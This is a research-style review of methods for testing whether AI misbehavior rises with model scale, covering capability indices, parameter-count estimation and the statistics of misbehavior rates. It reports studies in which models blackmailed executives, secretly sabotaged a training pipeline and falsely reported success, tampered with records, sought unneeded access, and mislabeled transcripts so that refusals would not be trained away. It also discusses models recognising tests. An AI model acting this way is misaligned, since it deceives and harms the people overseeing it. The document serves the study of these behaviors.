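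METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, developed the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so the two often rank models similarly. The time horizon is a natural choice for studying agents, but it depends on the same skills that many misbehavior tests require.

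### Crowded scores at the frontier

The index separates models least among the newest ones, which researchers care about most. Twelve leading models from nine developers, all released between June and August 2026, have scores ranging from 152.0 for GLM-5.2 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. Their 90% intervals average 4.7 points wide, nearly half of that range, so the order of neighboring models is mostly guesswork. Part of the uncertainty comes from each model's distance from the two anchors. Models close together share that part, so the gap between them may be better known than their separate intervals suggest. When scores are plotted on the horizontal axis, errors in them also tend to flatten a trend.

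Even perfect scores would leave a problem. If the slope of a trend is b, the standard deviation of capability among the tested models is s, and the scatter around the trend is e, the correlation is

r = bs / √(b²s² + e²)

Suppose a study covers models from several years, whose capability scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and finds a correlation of 0.6 between score and misbehavior. The twelve frontier models' scores have a standard deviation of about 3. With the same slope and scatter, their correlation would be only 0.15. If the true correlation were that weak, a study of twelve models would find a significant result about 7% of the time.

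Failing to find a trend among frontier models is therefore weak evidence against a trend over a wider range of capability. Adding older models widens the range, but those models were also trained with older methods. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation faded when they added models from 2026. A narrow range could partly explain this if the new models were closer together in capability than the old ones.

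### When the index and the test reward the same skill

The ECI includes tests of whether a model can operate a computer, use office software and finish long tasks. A model trained to be a better agent will improve at these tests and at the steps that blackmail requires, so agentic skill partly explains the correlation between ECI scores and blackmail rates.

The overlap can also lower the misbehavior rate, as when a better model solves a programming task without cheating. Tests that need no tools, such as asking a model a question it might lie about, are less affected.

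One way to reduce the circularity is to give each model a harmless task in the same simulated office, such as finding two related emails and writing to the right person about them. If every model in the comparison can do this almost every time, the remaining differences in blackmail rates are more likely to come from propensity than from ability. Another way is to use an index without agentic benchmarks, such as the mathematics version of the ECI. But that index would again partly reflect who developed each model, since it would move OpenAI's models up relative to Anthropic's.

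### Whether capability is what matters for risk

People who use capability scores have a good reply to much of this, which is that harm comes from what a model can do, not from its parameter count. If a small, well-trained model can do as much as a huge one, it deserves the same caution. On this view, size is only a rough guide to capability, so a capability score is a reasonable substitute for it. Some developers already work this way. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic used a version of the index in its risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview.

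Capability is also easier to forecast. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If misbehavior rose with ECI, a researcher could estimate how much worse it would be in a year without knowing the size of future models.

The reply works for someone deciding how closely to watch a model that already exists. It's weaker as a defense of the ECI, because benchmark performance isn't the same as capability in real use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, and they included the two models at the top of the index.

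A capability score doesn't help with decisions about scale itself. A developer choosing between a larger training run and more post-training needs to know how each would affect misbehavior, and a capability score combines the two. Regulators have a similar problem when their rules refer to compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators couldn't use a chart showing that misbehavior rises with ECI to judge whether that threshold is in the right place, since a model just below it could outscore one far above it.

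## Whether hidden parameter counts can be estimated from outside

Researchers have tried to estimate a closed model's size from how much it memorizes, how quickly it responds and its price. These estimates can distinguish a small model from a very large one, but they are much less useful at the frontier, where the errors may be as large as the differences between models.

### Recall of obscure facts

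*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it knows facts that it can't work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of Eliot, Maine (1810). A model has to store these facts in its weights, which hold only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from the capital of Norway to the country where Tadekho Hill is located (Canada). A model's score is its average accuracy across the tiers.

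Among open-weight models, the score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score. Li estimates a closed model's size by solving the equation for the parameter count. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so the base-10 logarithm of its parameter count in billions is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters.

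Li fitted the line to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and got an R² of 0.91. To check it, Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line to the others and predicted the missing model's size. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% interval extends about 3.2-fold in either direction.

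Factual recall has one clear advantage over capability scores for estimating a model's size, because better training lets a small new model reason as well as a large old one but doesn't seem to help it store more facts. Among 100 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026, the difference in recall between newer and older models of the same size was small enough to be chance. But at a given size, scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month.

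These are some of Li's estimates for closed models, in trillions of parameters:

| Model | Estimate | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 1.1 to 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 | 0.9 to 9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 to 6.9 |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 to 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 to 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.75 |

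The intervals are probably too narrow for the largest models, because the calibration includes only two model sizes of about a trillion parameters or more. Li leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the main list of estimates because Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers helped decide which questions went into the sixth tier, and this inflates that model's score.

Li's estimate for Grok 4 can be checked against one outside source. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Grok 4 would then have 3 trillion, 50% more than Li's estimate but well inside the interval.

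### Criticism of the factual test

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two main problems. One was that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, for instance because several researchers shared a name.

The larger problem was in the scoring. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so small models, which guess a lot, should have had negative scores on the hard tiers. Li's code raised those scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This made small models look better and flattened the line, so each extra point of accuracy corresponded to a larger increase in size, and the estimates for the best models became enormous.

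Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters and widened the 90% interval from 3.0-fold to 5.7-fold. Sturb and LawrenceC don't consider the new estimate reliable either. They think the change shows that the estimates depend too heavily on choices in the method, though they think the basic idea is sound. They also confirmed that factual recall hasn't improved over time for models of a given size.

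Li replied that an AI agent had generated the paper and code in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li had tried 12 combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, whose estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and concluded that "no single point estimate is honest." The revised version, which the table above uses, removes the penalty for wrong answers, drops 89 flawed questions and reports intervals.

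The estimates still depend on the scoring rule. With no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-4.1 appears to be four times the size of Claude Opus 4.7 (2.2 trillion parameters against 538 billion, with Opus's extended reasoning turned off). With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, both estimates are 1.2 trillion. With two points, Opus's estimate is slightly larger. Open-weight models can't be used to determine which rule is right, because all of these rules fit them about equally well.

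The formula can be far off even for open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the formula gives 181 billion when the model answers without reasoning and 2.2 trillion when it reasons first. For V4 Flash, which has 284 billion, it gives 1.5 trillion. Li also excluded from the calibration some open-weight models that refused too often or that post-training had degraded. A closed model with either problem could have a true size well outside the estimated interval.

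### Familiar texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, also measures memory, but with texts that nearly every model has seen in training. Nikolić gives each model short passages from 37 works, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and has it predict the next word. Larger models predict more of these words correctly. Nikolić measures accuracy at six passage lengths, both raw and relative to accuracy on four obscure texts, and combines the results into one index.

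This index closely predicted the sizes of 19 open-weight *dense* models, which use all their parameters on every token. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the other 18, every prediction was within a factor of two.

The method is much less precise for *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only part of the network. Many frontier models probably have this design, so for closed models Nikolić reports only a lower bound. This bound is either half the size that the index predicts or the size of the largest dense model that the closed model clearly beats, whichever is larger. The bound was correct for all 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models in the study, but it was often far below the true size. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has 1 trillion parameters, it was 111 billion.

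The bounds for closed models include 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 217 billion for GPT-5.3, and 111 billion for GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Several are exactly 405 billion because the largest dense model in the comparison is that size. These bounds are all compatible with the estimates from Li's formula for the same models, but the bound for Claude Sonnet 4, also 405 billion, is far above the 49 billion the formula gives. A bound of 111 billion would be consistent with almost any frontier model.

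Nikolić also offers a test of which of two models is larger. For each text, it takes the difference between the two models' average accuracies. If neither model were better, each difference would be equally likely to favor either one, so the test checks whether the real total is unusually large compared with the totals produced by flipping the signs of the differences. Among the dense models, about 91% of its positive results were correct, and it detected 87% of the pairs in which one model was larger.

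### Response times and prices

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates parameter counts from response times and the probabilities that some developers report for each output token. For open-weight models above 3 billion parameters, the estimates were off by about 53% on average when the method had first estimated the model's internal width accurately. The full procedure takes more than 200 billion tokens per model, which would cost more than $2 million at $10 per million tokens.

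Li writes that estimates from price and serving speed can be off by more than a factor of two because outsiders don't know what hardware a company uses or how many requests it processes together. Prices also reflect competition. Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Chinese developers still compete aggressively on price even as their models grow.

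### How random error flattens a trend

Suppose a researcher plots misbehavior against estimated sizes. Some models will be too far left and others too far right, which blurs the pattern and flattens the fitted line. If x is the true log₁₀ size, the slope shrinks on average to

fitted slope = true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(error))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. This shrinkage is called *attenuation*.

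A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. If it is threefold either way, the error's standard deviation is log₁₀(3) / 1.645, or about 0.29. For the 5.7-fold interval that Sturb and LawrenceC found, it is about 0.46. The effect depends on how much the true sizes vary:

| Models in the chart | Standard deviation of true log₁₀ size | Slope remaining, threefold interval | Slope remaining, 5.7-fold interval |
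| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier models only | 0.3 | 52% | 30% |
| Small models included | 0.8 | 88% | 75% |

If estimated parameter counts had a threefold interval, a true slope of 0.7 would appear as 0.36 among frontier models and 0.62 in the wider set. Correlations shrink by the square root of the factor that shrinks the slope, so a true correlation of 0.6 among frontier models would appear as 0.43. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 40 models instead of about 19.

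The frontier figure of 0.3 may be too high. The 33 models in Li's list of frontier estimates have a standard deviation of 0.32, and random error of 0.29 alone would produce most of that. Subtracting the variances leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.14, which would preserve only about 18% of the slope. This calculation is rough because some of the 33 are versions of the same model and their errors are probably related. But it suggests that the estimates are of little use for telling which frontier models are larger.

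A researcher who knows the attenuation factor can divide the fitted slope by it. This removes the bias on average, but widens the confidence interval by the same proportion and doesn't recover the lost statistical power.

### Errors linked to safety training

The attenuation formula assumes that errors are unrelated to a model's true size or how often it misbehaves. That assumption may not hold for Li's test, which gives a model no credit for declining to answer, even if it knows the answer. Training a model to be cautious can therefore make it look smaller.

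Refusals can greatly lower a model's estimated size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions in the fifth tier, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. Their overall scores were 72.6% and 51.1%, which the formula converts to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Anthropic very probably didn't make its new model 22 times smaller. Li treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

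If the models that refuse most also misbehave least, underestimating their size biases the trend upward. Suppose two companies each have a model with 1 trillion parameters. One model blackmails in only 5% of runs because of its safety training, but it also refuses so many factual questions that its size is estimated at 300 billion parameters. The other blackmails in 40% of runs, and its size is estimated correctly. A chart of the two would show misbehavior rising steeply with size, even though the models are equally large.

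The same bias could exaggerate a real upward trend or hide a downward one. If the true trend is upward, attenuation can partly offset this bias by pulling the slope toward zero, but there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel exactly.

A model that refuses factual questions doesn't necessarily behave well. Claude Opus 4 scored 51.1% on Li's test, yet Anthropic found that it blackmailed in 96% of runs. On a chart of blackmail rate against estimated size, it would look like a small model with a very high rate, which would pull the trend downward. A researcher can check for this by comparing refusal rates on the factual test with misbehavior rates across the models being studied. If the two rates are related, the estimated sizes will bias the trend.

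The familiar-text method seems less vulnerable. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4 has 572 billion parameters, about the same as Sonnet 4.6, before Nikolić halves the estimate to get a bound. The two methods also disagree about Anthropic's smallest models. Li's scores imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 is less than half the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Nikolić's bound is 49 billion for Haiku 4.5 and 35 billion for 3.5 Haiku. But training a model not to reproduce books, perhaps for copyright reasons, would make it look smaller on Nikolić's test too.

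### What parameter count leaves out

Even an exact parameter count wouldn't be enough to calculate training compute, which is roughly 6 × the parameters active on each token × the number of training tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. If it was trained on as many tokens as Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model that uses all its parameters for each token, the smaller model would have used about 60% more compute.

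Li's test measures total parameters better than active ones. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC think this gap is partly an artifact of the narrow range of active parameters, which is between 10 and 40 billion for most of the models.

The share of parameters that are active varies between models, from about 4% for Qwen3-Next (3 of 80 billion) to 16% for Baidu's Ernie 4.5 (47 of 300 billion). A closed model with exactly 2 trillion parameters could therefore have anywhere from 75 to 313 billion active ones. If it trained on between 15 and 60 trillion tokens, its pretraining compute could be anywhere from about 7 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 17-fold range that includes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. None of these methods estimates the number of training tokens.

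Parameter estimates also don't measure how much reinforcement learning a model has had. This training can use a great deal of compute without adding parameters, and it probably teaches a model few obscure facts. If more reinforcement learning makes models cheat more, a chart of cheating against parameter count could fail to show the effect. If developers do more of this training on their larger models, the chart could make the effect look like a result of size.

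The factual test can also identify closed models that probably share the same weights or base model. Independently trained models rarely give the same wrong answer about an obscure fact. Li found that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56% of the questions both got wrong, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 on 8 of 9. Models built from the same base usually have the same parameter count, so differences in their misbehavior must come from something else. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of questions both models get wrong is often small, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer on 38% of 21 such questions despite coming from different companies.

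### Whether a ranking by size is enough

The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models, so some errors in their estimated sizes don't affect it. For example, if Li's line is wrong above a trillion parameters but higher scores still mean larger models, the estimated sizes will be wrong but still in the right order.

But noisy estimates produce a noisy ranking. With a threefold interval and a true standard deviation of 0.3, about one in four pairs of frontier models would be in the wrong order, or about one in nine if small models are included. Refusals can also reorder models, and DeepSeek V4 Flash ranks above V4 Pro when neither reasons before answering, although Pro is more than five times larger.

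Nikolić's pairwise test avoids factual questions, but its 91% accuracy comes from dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model that beats a dense one very likely has more total parameters, but one that beats another mixture-of-experts model may just use more of its parameters at a time. Nikolić's index estimates rank the 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models fairly well (Spearman correlation of 0.79 with their true sizes), but those models range from 80 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

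For closed models, the best available check is to compare the two memory tests. Li and Nikolić both tested 18 of the same closed models without extended reasoning, from GPT-5.4 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. The Spearman correlation between their rankings is only about 0.57, or 0.74 without Claude Sonnet 4. Li's formula puts GPT-4.1 at about 44 times the size of Sonnet 4, while Nikolić's index puts Sonnet 4 at almost five times the size of GPT-4.1.

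If the two tests are equally accurate and make independent errors, a correlation of 0.57 between them means each correlates at about 0.75 with the true size order. A true rank correlation of 0.6 between size and misbehavior would then be measured as about 0.45. So a ranking may be enough to detect a strong trend across models of very different sizes, but not a moderate one among a dozen frontier models.

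## How much measured misbehavior rates vary between runs, prompts and scenarios

A chart of misbehavior against model size can be wrong because of errors in the measured misbehavior rates as well as in the estimated sizes. Some of the error in a rate is due to chance, which researchers can calculate and reduce by running the test more times. The rest comes from choices such as the wording of the prompt. These choices affect every run in the same way, so repeating the test doesn't reveal the error they cause.

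### The interval around a single rate

If a model misbehaves in 5 of 20 runs, the 95% interval for its misbehavior rate is 6% to 44%. This uses the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of runs. The formula is unreliable at low rates. For 1 run in 20, the interval starts below zero. For 0 in 20, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model certainly never misbehaves.

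The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the measured rate. Its two limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96.

| Result | Measured rate | Wilson 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
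| 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| 25 of 100 | 25% | 18% to 34% |

It takes about 380 clean runs to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the usual formula on simulated evaluations with known true rates. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the formula for large samples, but with 100 questions its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely also gives an upper limit of 16% when 0 of 20 runs show misbehavior.

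Measured misbehavior rates of zero are now common. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 nano took no misaligned action in any of 24 versions of the agentic misalignment tests, with 20 samples of each. If a model's true rate was the same in all 24 versions, it was probably below 0.8%. Models that all score zero can't be ranked, so their scores can't be used to tell whether the rate rises or falls with scale among them.

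### Twenty runs per model

When researchers compare several models, the measured rates differ partly by chance and partly because the models really behave differently:

variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average of p(1 − p)/n

Running the test five times as often divides the second term by five and leaves the first unchanged.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the main recent study of misbehaving agents, shows how large each source of variation can be. It followed up Anthropic's original blackmail experiments with new scenarios, in which an AI auditor played the people and simulated the office software around the tested model. To estimate how often a behavior occurs, the team ran each scenario 20 times per model, had GPT-5.5 classify the transcripts and calculated Wilson confidence intervals for the rates.

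In the pipeline-sabotage scenario, the tested model works as a research agent at an AI company. The team plans to train another model in a way the agent believes would remove that model's ability to withdraw consent. After the project lead overrules its objection, the agent can do the work, refuse, interfere openly or interfere in secret. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, secretly replaced the data that controlled the training change with zeros, then reported a successful run.

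| Model | Secret sabotage | Open interference | Either, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 95% (76% to 99%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 65% (43% to 82%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 55% (34% to 74%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 55% (34% to 74%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 | 0 each | 8 each | 40% (22% to 61%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 35% (18% to 57%) |
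| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 | 0 each | 5 each | 25% (11% to 47%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 15% (5% to 36%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 10% (3% to 30%) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly differs from the others in secret sabotage. A rerun could easily change most of the remaining order. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs can show that a behavior recurs but are "not enough to rank models by rate." With 20 runs per model, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models only if their rates are about as far apart as 25% and 65%. With 100 runs per model, rates of 25% and 43% are far enough apart.

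The twelve rates in the last column have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and sampling error accounts for about 18% of their variance. But much of the real variation comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the other eleven models, sampling error accounts for more than a third of the variance. With 100 runs per model, that share would fall to about 10%.

Sampling error in the rates also weakens the measured correlation with size, as errors in estimated size do. Among those eleven models, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.48 with 20 runs and 0.57 with 100. Runs beyond 100 could add at most 0.03, so the money would be better spent on more models or scenarios.

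### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* estimates each AI model's true misbehavior rate and how much those rates vary between models at the same time. It treats the true rates as draws from a shared distribution, so each AI model's results help estimate the others' rates. The less data there is on an AI model, the more its estimate moves toward the group's average, which statisticians call *partial pooling*.

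A simple version for the eleven models would give about 65% of the weight to a model's own rate and 35% to the average of all eleven, which is 37%. The estimate for Opus 4.7 would rise from 10% to about 19%, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 would fall from 65% to about 55%. The models would stay in the same order, and a second set of runs would usually find rates closer to these estimates than to the original ones.

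*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software developed at AISI for this, partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The software can include separate levels for developers, scenarios and repeated runs, so it can estimate how much of the variation comes from each. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a similar method for a single AI system, grouping results by prompt wording to estimate how much performance depends on the wording when there is only enough money for a few trials.

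Partial pooling assumes that the models are similar enough to treat as one group. Including Gemini 3.1 Pro would pull its estimate toward those of the other models, even if its training makes it unlike them. Estimating a separate average for each developer helps, but many developers in these comparisons have only one or two models.

### Scenarios tuned on particular models

Lynch and colleagues also explain why their rates can't be compared fairly across models, even with more runs. They were looking for striking failures, so they wrote scenarios, tried them on a few models and revised them. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model might have a low rate only because nobody had looked for a version of the scenario that would make it misbehave.

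The size of this bias depends on how much a model's misbehavior rate varies with the details of a scenario. Suppose a model's sabotage rate averages 30% across possible versions of a scenario, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If researchers test ten versions on that model and keep the one with the highest rate, that rate will be about 53% on average. A second model that has the same average but reacts to different details would still sabotage in about 30% of runs of the chosen version.

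The study's other results show how much the ranking of models can change between scenarios. In one scenario, a company founder hides a payment to himself, and the team counted how often models tampered with the records. Grok 4.3, which rarely interfered in the sabotage scenario, tampered with them in 19 of 20 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 6. Tuning a scenario on a model doesn't guarantee that the model will misbehave often in it. The team developed this scenario largely on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but Opus 4.5 tampered with the records in only 2 runs.

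If researchers tune their scenarios on the most capable models available, misbehavior can appear to rise with scale even when it doesn't. Reusing an old scenario can have the opposite effect, because newer models may not react to details that researchers chose to provoke older ones.

### Three lines of instructions

Prompt wording can change the misbehavior rate more than any plausible difference in model size. In the seven-model blackmail study, the researchers added three lines to the prompt saying that the model should use all available information, including personal information, and that all strategies were acceptable. Ministral 8B's blackmail rate rose from 18% to 68%. When they instead told it not to jeopardize human safety, the rate fell to 8%.

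The interval around the original 18% runs from 12% to 27%, so it includes neither of the other rates. It reflects the variation expected from repeating the same test with the same prompt. If a tenfold increase in size added 0.7 to the log-odds of misbehavior, as in the earlier examples, Ministral would have to be more than 1,000 times larger to match the effect of those three lines.

A change in wording that affected every model equally would leave a scale trend intact. But models respond very differently. These are the blackmail rates for four DeepSeek models, from oldest to newest, with and without the safety instruction:

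| Model | No added instruction | Told not to jeopardize human safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |

The newer models look worse without the instruction, but with it the two newest blackmail less than the two older ones. Both prompts are reasonable, so the choice of prompt can reverse a trend, just as the choice of scoring rule can.

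*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared ten open-weight models on five benchmarks, using five versions of each prompt. The correlation between a model's size and how much its results varied with the prompt ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, depending on the benchmark. With ten models, none of these correlations is significant, and the benchmarks measured accuracy, not misbehavior. The results don't support a simple correction for prompt sensitivity based on model size.

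The best reason to test a particular prompt is that people use it. Elstner describes experiments that varied the prompt, tools and stakes in four realistic settings. Without extra encouragement, agents almost never schemed, and the highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Instructions that the researchers wrote to encourage scheming could produce high rates, but instructions taken from real commercial agents rarely did. The three lines in the blackmail study were also more explicit than most real prompts, so the 68% is better evidence of what Ministral can be pushed to do than of what its users are likely to see.

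### Other scenarios and repeated studies

A model's misbehavior rate in one scenario is also a poor predictor of its rate in another. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed the executive, leaked documents in 49% of runs, and let the executive die in 11%.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (NIST, *New Report*). The second has a wider interval because the benchmark contains only some of those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

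The uncertainty in an average misbehavior rate depends on whether the average describes only the scenarios tested or a wider range of behavior. Ministral 8B blackmailed in 18% of runs, leaked documents in 98% and let an executive die in 16%, an average of 44%. With 100 runs of each scenario, the standard error of that average is about 2 points for these three scenarios alone. If the scenarios are treated as a sample of all the harmful things an office agent might do, the sample size is only three and the standard error is about 27 points, which more runs of the same scenarios would hardly reduce.

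Small changes within a scenario can also change the measured rate. In the blackmail test, the company's new direction conflicts with the model's goal, and an executive is about to replace the model. Removing either pressure cut Gemma 3 12B's blackmail rate from 28% to 1% or less. With only the threat of replacement, DeepSeek Chat still blackmailed in 24% of runs. A study using that version would find almost no misbehavior among the small models and a substantial rate for DeepSeek Chat, which could look like a steep increase with scale.

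Attempts to repeat the same test can produce different results. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate was 80% in Anthropic's original study and 91% in the replication. If both used 100 runs, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. The replication used a version of the test that AISI had adapted to other software, reached the models through an intermediary service and used GPT-4o to classify the responses. Any of these could have contributed to the gap. Many of the differences between models in a modest scale trend would be no larger than 11 points.

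### Longer tasks

The longer an agent works, the more chances it has to misbehave. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models a total of 2,800 administrator tasks on a simulated Linux computer. An AI judge looked for *power-seeking*, such as a model giving itself access or resources that the task didn't need. Each model worked through ten tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task.

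The judge flagged power-seeking in 1.0% of tasks that took five turns or fewer, and in 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. Azarm and colleagues treat the number of turns as a measure of difficulty. Among attempts at the same task, each extra turn still raised the odds of power-seeking by about 22%, so the pattern doesn't come only from a few long tasks that tend to elicit power-seeking.

Most of the increase could come from longer tasks giving models more turns in which to seek power, rather than from difficulty. A model with a constant 0.33% chance of power-seeking on every turn would seek power in about 1% of three-turn tasks and 6% of 18-turn tasks. Differences between models may also explain some of the increase. The relationship was significant within Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, but not within Claude Opus 4.6 or three others. In some of its longer runs, Gemini finished a task and began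 another without instructions, which Azarm and colleagues think was confusion more than a bid for power.

Task length is a confounder when misbehavior rates are compared across models of different capability. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. It had a power-seeking rate of zero, but it completed at most 43% of its tasks in any version of the test. Models that keep trying have more opportunities to misbehave than models that give up early or solve the task quickly. Raising the turn limit could therefore strengthen or weaken a measured trend with scale, even if the models stay the same. Reporting misbehavior per turn as well as per task is one way to check for this.

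### Settings and judges

Users can set how long many models reason before answering, and this setting can also change the results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful, and then tested whether they would take opportunities to gain resources or influence. When it could reason first, a copy trained on three-quarters harmful examples answered almost exactly like a copy trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than the copy trained only on good advice. Azarm and colleagues tested every model at its developer's default setting, which is a natural choice but means that the models may have reasoned for different amounts of time.

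More reasoning doesn't change misbehavior rates in the same direction on every test. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), it slightly increased how often models exploited flaws in their tasks, though the size of the increase differed a lot between models.

Kaplan also measured how much the results varied when the model stayed the same. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Most of this noise came from the model's own randomness, and only 2% to 16% came from the AI judge. Running the same model on different servers also changed its misbehavior rate by up to about 3 points.

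A consistent judge can still be wrong. In SysAdmin, the judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. Removing the other 11 lowered the overall rate from 1.8% to 1.4%. Azarm and colleagues checked only a sample of the 2,749 unflagged tasks and assumed that the judge had missed nothing among them. If 1% of those tasks did contain misbehavior, the true number of cases would be about 67 instead of 40.

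Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculated how much uncertainty researchers miss when they ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. In his safety and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been, so the correct confidence intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide.

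A judge model's labels can also be biased by how they will be used. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When they told Claude Opus 4.8 that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals away, it wrongly labeled 74% of the transcripts as compliant. When they told it that a "compliant" label would have this effect, it mislabeled only 3% this way. A tighter limit on output length lowered the first error rate to 50%, because it cut off some answers before Opus gave a label. GPT-5.5, which judged the sabotage runs, gave the wrong label 11% of the time in the same experiment.

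### Models that recognize a test

All of these problems could affect models of any size. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is more troublesome because it may increase with capability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three developers of closed models did better than its predecessors. This measures what models can detect when asked, which may be more than they notice or act on unprompted.

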